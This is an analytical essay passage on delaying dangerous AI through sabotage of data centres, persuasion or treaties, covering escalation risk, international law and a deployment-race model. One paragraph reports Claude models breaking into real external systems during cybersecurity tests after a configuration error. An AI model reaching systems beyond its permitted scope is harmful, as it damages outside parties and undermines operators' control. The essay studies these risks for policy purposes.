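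The time gained depends on what the next dangerous system requires. If it mostly requires good ideas, China might build it about seven months after the Americans would have. If it requires a training run that only the largest sites can handle, China could be more than two years away, and the Americans would recover first. China could shorten that delay by linking several sites or getting more foreign chips.

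### What would shorten or lengthen the delay

The calculation assumes that the attacker physically ruins the chips, which most software attacks would not do. If an attack only wiped the disks, an operator with copies stored elsewhere would lose the work done since the last copy and the time needed to clean the machines, which might be days or weeks. Spare chips would similarly shorten the delay if the chips were ruined.

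Better algorithms also speed up recovery. If the computation needed for a given level of ability kept falling by two-thirds each year, losing half the chips would delay dangerous AI by about three months instead of five, and losing all of them by six months instead of nine. But researchers need chips to test their ideas, so algorithms would probably improve more slowly after a large attack.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that performance per chip in leading systems improved 1.6-fold a year, so a developer buying replacement chips nine months later could match its old computing power with about 30% fewer of them. The model already includes this improvement, but the developer would also need less space for its chips.

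If an attacker destroyed every chip at all 86 data-centre sites in Epoch's database at once, the world would lose an estimated 44% of its AI computing power, and the industry would replace the chips in less than five months. Having so much computing power at so few sites helps an attacker. The largest sites are growing faster than the world total, so a few successful attacks may soon do more damage than they would today.

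Bombs could cause a longer delay than software because they also destroy buildings and power equipment. Epoch finds that the biggest data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years. A developer whose data centre was bombed might lose much of that time if it had nowhere else to put new chips, whereas one whose chips were ruined by software could install new ones in the same racks.

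Software has a different advantage, which is that the victim may not know what is wrong, as happened with Stuxnet. Corrupting a five-month training run could waste nearly all of it if nobody noticed until the end. The staff would then have to work out which of their other results they could trust. This might cause a longer delay than openly destroying a tenth of the chips, but it would be harder to repeat because the company would check its later runs more carefully.

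### Whether AI gives software attacks a longer reach

Building Stuxnet took a lot of specialised knowledge. If Natanz was the target, Stuxnet's creators knew details of the plant's equipment that the IAEA did not. Lindsay argues that this kind of complexity makes cyberattacks harder, and defence more feasible, than people generally think. But he was writing about human programmers, and AI has since become very good at hacking.

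*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. If models can do this by accident, a government that used them deliberately could presumably attack many more targets at once than a team of human hackers could.

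That is still some way from stopping a rival's AI project. A model can break into a company's network by finding one mistake, but to cause a long delay it would also have to reach the machines that run the training, find the backups and do damage that the staff couldn't quickly repair. The incidents are good evidence that AI can break in, but little evidence of whether it can do the rest.

AI data centres might be easier to attack than Natanz in one way, because many of them use the same few kinds of chip and similar software. A flaw in that software could let an attacker into dozens of sites, but a single fix could then protect them all. Glaser calls cyber weapons effectively single-use because a victim can usually find and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Victims can also copy the weapon and use it themselves.

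Defenders can use AI to search their own systems for flaws before anyone attacks, and they have better access to the source code than attackers do. Because open-weight models trail closed ones, companies with early access to the best models have some time to fix flaws before criminals get equally good tools. A government with its own leading model would already have such tools.

There is little evidence yet about who is winning. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and found no detectable increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident since the launch of Claude Fable 5. This is mildly reassuring, but the period was short, and a state preparing to sabotage a data centre would have little interest in ordinary people's accounts.

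AI probably helps a leader attack followers more than it helps followers attack a leader, since the leading developer has the best models for both attack and defence. Lindsay similarly thought Stuxnet showed that cyberattacks slightly increase the power of strong countries over weak ones. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on the lagging country being able to sabotage the leader.

### Persuasion and agreements

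Rival projects in other countries limit the delay from a law as much as they limit the delay from sabotage. If campaigners persuaded Congress to halt every American AI project and no other country followed, Scher et al.'s estimate implies that dangerous AI would be delayed by around six months. Destroying every American AI chip would gain the same amount of time, but would require an attack. Chatbots' effects on opinion fade within months, but the law would have to last only six months to achieve this delay. The fading would matter more if supporters needed to keep the law in force while they persuaded other countries.

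If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing to stop anyone else, Scher and his co-authors expect that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. They admit nobody knows how far today's best models are from superintelligence, so the danger might take longer to arrive. But a two-country halt would delay dangerous AI roughly three or four times as long as a halt by the United States alone, and longer than any of the sabotage delays in the table above.

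A worldwide agreement would leave no rival outside it, so the length of the delay would depend on how well countries complied. Smuggling is one weakness. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this consistent with more than $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, $3 billion would buy 96,000 H100s, which could complete the largest training run allowed by the MIRI draft in about seven hours. However, China had no reason to enforce the export rules that those chips evaded, whereas under an agreement its officials would be expected to help find smuggled chips.

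Other countries have tried to slow Iran's nuclear programme by agreement as well as by sabotage and force. The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran to 5,060 operating centrifuges and let inspectors see far more of its programme than before. Its main limits held from January 2016 until mid-2019, about three and a half years. That is much longer than the delay most analysts now attribute to Stuxnet, and longer than all but the highest estimates for the 2025 strikes. The deal failed for political reasons after President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and by May 2025 Iran had produced more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Iran's parliament responded to the strikes that June with a law against cooperating with the IAEA, and inspectors lost their access.

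An AI agreement that lasted three and a half years would be much better than a six-month delay, but far shorter than the decades that Scher and his co-authors think may be necessary. Companies might also catch up quickly after it ended if chip factories had kept working. The draft would allow supervised chip production to continue, so a country that withdrew could have access to far more computing power than when it joined, unless the other members managed to enforce the terms on withdrawal.

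| | Reach | Duration | What must be repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software sabotage | Projects that the attacker can find and break into | Days or weeks if backups survive; up to about nine months if every chip is ruined; six or seven months at most if China is left alone | The attacks, against ever more chips and usually through new flaws |
| Persuasion | Countries whose governments act on it | About six months if only the United States halts; longer if other countries follow | Campaigning, until a law passes and whenever someone tries to repeal it |
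| International agreement | All members, and other countries if members can enforce it | A couple of years if it covers only the United States and China; possibly decades if it covers the world and holds | Inspections, chip tracking and tighter limits as algorithms improve, with renewed support from each new government |

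## Whether avoiding physical force lowers the risk of war

Because factories keep replacing lost chips, a state that relied on sabotage would have to attack its rival repeatedly, and the rival might retaliate each time. Supporters of software attacks argue that such attacks make it easier for both sides to avoid escalation. The attacker can deny responsibility, the victim can play down the damage, probably nobody dies, and engineers can restart a corrupted training run. Opponents argue that a state facing permanent defeat will respond to the loss, and won't much care whether a virus or a missile caused it.

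### What the victim stands to lose

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND argued in 2025 that MAIM would be ineffective and destabilising. Mazarr restates their case in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. In their view, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of attack isn't credible. Spies could not judge a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Each side would watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia".

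The first of these objections partly weakens the last, since a threat that nobody believes shouldn't frighten anyone. But a threat can be too weak to stop a project and still be alarming. A government that found foreign malware in its data centres might fear there was more in its missile controls.

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) examines what would tempt a state to attack before a rival became stronger. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, lists the variables in its framework: how the balance of power is expected to shift, how well an attack would work, what it would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely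 to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. Under MAIM, by contrast, attacks would mainly come from followers trying to stop the leader.

In this framework, using software has mixed effects on the risk of war. A cyberattack seems less drastic than an air strike, so a victim may have less reason to retaliate, but leaders may also be more willing to order one. A cyberattack also does nothing about the shift in power that the victim fears. According to LawAI, a group that studies law and AI, states that expect to lose their nuclear deterrent will turn to high-risk strategies to keep it.

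Clark concludes that the risk of attack is highest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive, lasting military advantage. The demonstrations that Critch and Christiano favour could therefore make war more likely if they convinced officials that AGI was powerful but not that its builders might lose control of it.

### How people have responded to cyberattacks

In *Escalation firebreaks in the cyber, conventional, and nuclear domains*, Kreps and Schneider (2019) ran a survey experiment on the American public. They varied whether a hypothetical enemy attack on the United States was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and asked how the country should respond. People were considerably less willing to retaliate with force after a cyberattack, even when they thought it was about as serious as the other attacks.

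Experts in war games have shown similar caution. Schneider reviewed six annual games that the US Naval War College held between 2011 and 2016. In five of them, players launched cyberattacks only after conventional fighting had begun, partly because they worried about escalation.

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) tested a more dangerous situation in a later series of games, in which 580 players led a fictional nuclear-armed state through a crisis. Some groups had a cyber weapon that could disrupt the enemy's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable, and others faced both conditions or neither. Players who feared for their own system did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The bigger problem was overconfidence among players with the cyber weapon, who tended to plan more aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerable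 players were also more inclined to delegate or automate launch decisions, which raises the risk of an accidental launch.

The best real comparison is again Iran, whose nuclear programme suffered both kinds of attack. Iran did not respond to Stuxnet with military force. Its president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in some centrifuges, and said experts had dealt with them. American prosecutors later charged seven Iranians over cyberattacks on 46 organisations, mostly banks, between late 2011 and mid-2013. A leaked document from the US National Security Agency (NSA) described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western action against Iran's nuclear programme. American officials also blamed Iran for wiping about 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012.

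When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel and then attacked an American air base in Qatar. This supports the view that software provokes a milder response than bombing. But Israel had also killed Iranian generals and scientists, which would probably have provoked retaliation even without an attack on those sites. Iran also took time to discover Stuxnet and work out who had made it, and by then the immediate crisis had passed.

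None of this evidence involves a state that expected to lose its independence for good. Survey respondents and war-game players don't have to live with the results of their choices, and Iran could be patient because Stuxnet set it back only months. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) observes that publicly known cyber operations have largely fallen short of strategic expectations and that most have served tactical purposes. Victims may have stayed calm because the attacks achieved so little. A cyberattack that could stop a superpower's AI project would be far more valuable to the attacker, and there is no record of how a victim would react to one.

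Repetition also matters. If each attack has an independent chance p of starting a war, the chance that n attacks start one is

risk = 1 − (1 − p)^n

A milder method can be more dangerous overall if leaders use it more often. Suppose a cyberattack has a 5% chance of starting a war and an air strike has a 20% chance. Five cyberattacks would carry a risk of about 23%, slightly more than one air strike. These numbers are invented, and air strikes might need repeating too.

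### Mistaking progress, accidents and intentions

In AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold describes two mistakes a state could make when watching its rival. American spies might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud service. That mistake could cause an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new model design that put China far ahead, which could let China win.

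Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes.

- Chips and data centres are easier to count than better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 partly because its developers had made it with less hardware.
- A breakthrough may happen faster than spies can report it and leaders can respond.
- Many laboratories, some with several sites, may be involved.
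- Spying itself can provoke a crisis, since the victim can't easily tell whether the spy wants to monitor its progress or steal its secrets.

Uncertainty can also raise the risk of war. If two governments each expect to be attacked as soon as they look close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack first. Secrecy and disinformation add to the uncertainty. A state may pretend to be behind to avoid sabotage, and rivals who know this may distrust even honest signs that it is behind.

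Software sabotage adds the risk that a state will mistake an accident for an attack. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and the crashes also disrupted hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike said the same day that the failure was not a cyberattack.

Officials could accept that explanation without having to decide that day whether to retaliate. If China had just threatened to sabotage American AI projects, officials might have been much slower to believe it. A government that expects sabotage will also update its security software more often, and those updates may cause more of the failures that look like sabotage.

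Failures are also routine in AI training. Meta reported in 2024 that training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips had involved 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. An attacker who wants to avoid retaliation could easily hide sabotage among so many faults. But when a rival's cluster fails on its own, a state known for denying its cyberattacks will find it hard to prove its innocence, a problem that rarely arises with missile strikes.

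Undetected attacks can be dangerous too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Even published advice can look more threatening than its writers intended. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from a Washington think tank, recommends a scenario exercise on when and how the US government might act to block a Chinese AGI project. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes the report as suggesting military strikes, which goes well beyond recommending an exercise. A foreign official who read only the summary could easily mistake the report for a plan of attack.

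### Whether the race is already an act of war

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM. Poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened states towards early attacks. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer open war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models. MAIM would at least add warnings, talks and limited steps before that point.

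They also reject the RAND critics' description of threatened sabotage as "unilateral and coercive". In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the one coercing others, so its bid can count as an act of war, and sabotaging that bid as self-defence.

A policy for stopping dangerous AI should be compared with an AI race, not with peace, but it can still add to the dangers of that race. To make its threat believable, a government might plant malware in a rival's systems in advance and announce what would trigger an attack. If the rival then did what it had been warned against, the government would have to attack or lose credibility.

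Mazarr also doubts that a race would produce one decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to reach some fields well before others, so no state could suddenly dominate the rest. When he wrote in 2026, neither American nor Chinese leaders seemed to expect imminent strategic defeat. If he is right, MAIM might lead governments to fear a moment that never comes. But if AI research suddenly accelerates, governments may have good reason to fear it, and Hendrycks and Khoja's preparations would look wiser.

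The self-defence argument has little support in international law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the threat or use of force against another state, and Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Building a powerful technology is not an armed attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor and claimed self-defence, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the strike.

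Some lawyers accept that a state may strike first against an imminent attack. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, takes a fairly broad view of what counts as imminent. Most of its experts thought a state could act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself if the enemy was clearly committed to attacking. An intelligence recursion might well be a rival's last chance to respond, but it would be much harder to show that the developer had decided to attack anyone.

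The second edition of the Tallinn Manual (2017) treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. Severity matters most, but other factors include how directly and quickly the harm followed, how intrusive the operation was, and whether a military or a state was involved.

| Operation against an AI project | Likely legal status |
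|---|---|
| Copying files to judge its progress | Not a use of force, though it may break other rules |
| Corrupting a training run without damaging equipment | Disputed; often below the level of force, but possibly unlawful interference |
| Making large numbers of chips fail permanently | Probably a use of force |
| Cutting power to a region, with many deaths | A use of force and probably an armed attack |
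| Hitting a data centre with missiles | A use of force and normally an armed attack |

Most governments hold that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, to which a state may respond with force. The experts behind the manual's first edition agreed that Stuxnet was a use of force but disagreed about whether it was an armed attack. The United States holds that any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defence. On that view, if a state used software to ruin an American cluster, the United States might lawfully respond with an air strike, provided the strike was necessary and proportionate.

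Charter law also covers threats of force. A secret operation that only corrupts data might fall below the threshold for a use of force, while a public threat to bomb a data centre could be unlawful. This is a problem for MAIM, which depends on rivals knowing about the threat. The MIRI draft handles this better for its members, because they would agree in advance when others could act against them, but that consent would not bind countries outside the agreement.

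### What a first-strike model can explain

David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025, offers a formal reason why an AI race may lack the restraint that fear gave the nuclear powers. In its nuclear case, the prize needed to justify striking first is

V = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

where I is the initial cost, π the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal, and D the damage if the enemy retaliates. With I = 1 and D = 100, a strike with a 50% chance of success needs a prize of more than 102, and doubling D raises that to 202. The worse the war would be, the more a state has to gain before it will start one.

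For the AI race, Tan uses the same letters differently. The move is now deploying AGI, V is its value, π is the chance that it is safe, and D is the harm that an unsafe one does to everybody. If the rival deploys first, the state that waited gets nothing from a safe AGI and still suffers D from an unsafe one. The expected harm therefore appears both in the payoff from deploying (on the left) and in the payoff from waiting (on the right), and cancels out:

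π × V − (1 − π) × D − I = −(1 − π) × D

V = I / π

| Chance of success (π) | Prize needed for a nuclear first strike | Prize needed to deploy AGI first |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 102 | 2 |

The last column stays the same however large D becomes. At 50%, a state would deploy an AGI worth only 3, even though it expected to lose by doing so, because it would expect to lose more if its rival deployed first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

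A developer has more reason to deploy first if it believes it is more careful than its rival. With D = 100, a developer that thinks its AGI is just one percentage point more likely to be safe gains 100 × 0.01 = 1 by going first, which covers the whole initial cost. It would then deploy even if the AGI were worth almost nothing. Tan argues that, for the same reason, a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs.

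The result depends heavily on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will certainly deploy. Suppose instead that the rival does so with probability q, and that otherwise nobody deploys. The harm no longer cancels completely, and the threshold becomes

V = (I + (1 − q) × (1 − π) × D) / π

With π at 50%, the threshold is 2 if the rival is certain to deploy, 12 if it is 90% likely to, and 52 if it is 50% likely to. Even a modest chance that the rival will hold back therefore restores much of the restraint. A verified agreement or a reliable ability to sabotage the rival could provide that chance.

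Tan also assumes that coming second is worth nothing. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, which might be slow or fail. If the follower could expect 40% of the benefits, the threshold at 50% safety would rise from 2 to 10, and with an equal split neither side would gain by going first. Tan therefore recommends sharing the benefits as well as verification. He warns that verification alone could calm the early race but cause a rush at the end, when the follower learns that the leader is about to succeed.

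The model explains why states might deploy unsafe AGI, but it doesn't include attacks on a rival's computers. In a decision about such an attack, the harm from war would not cancel out, because a state that did nothing would avoid the war. Fear of war should still restrain an attacker unless it expects defeat by AGI to be about as bad as war. For the same reason, a victim might accept the loss of a training run but risk nuclear war to prevent its own permanent subjugation, even if the attacker used only software.

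### Making defeat less frightening

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also improve its intelligence gathering, keep investing enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society and data centres harder to disrupt. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want to deter conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. If an attack could destroy only a small part of a country's computing power, rivals would have less reason to attack.

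Spreading a cluster over many hardened sites would also protect dangerous projects, because a rival would find the cluster hard to stop even if its owner were losing control of the AI. Someone who considers war the greater danger should welcome this, but someone who expects an unaligned superintelligence to kill everyone should be much more worried by it.

A leading state could instead try to convince its rivals that it would not use AGI to destroy them. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies two obstacles. An aggressive state could also promise restraint, then break the promise once it was dominant and few penalties would matter to it. Even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it has overwhelming power.

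The leading country's promise not to crush other countries need not be fully credible to help prevent war. A rival may already doubt that AGI can deliver total dominance, that the leader will achieve it, or that the leader would want to crush other countries. Slightly more doubt about the leader's hostility might be enough to keep the rival from going to war. Sabotage makes the promise less credible, because a government that finds foreign malware in its training cluster has little reason to believe reassurances from the country that put it there.
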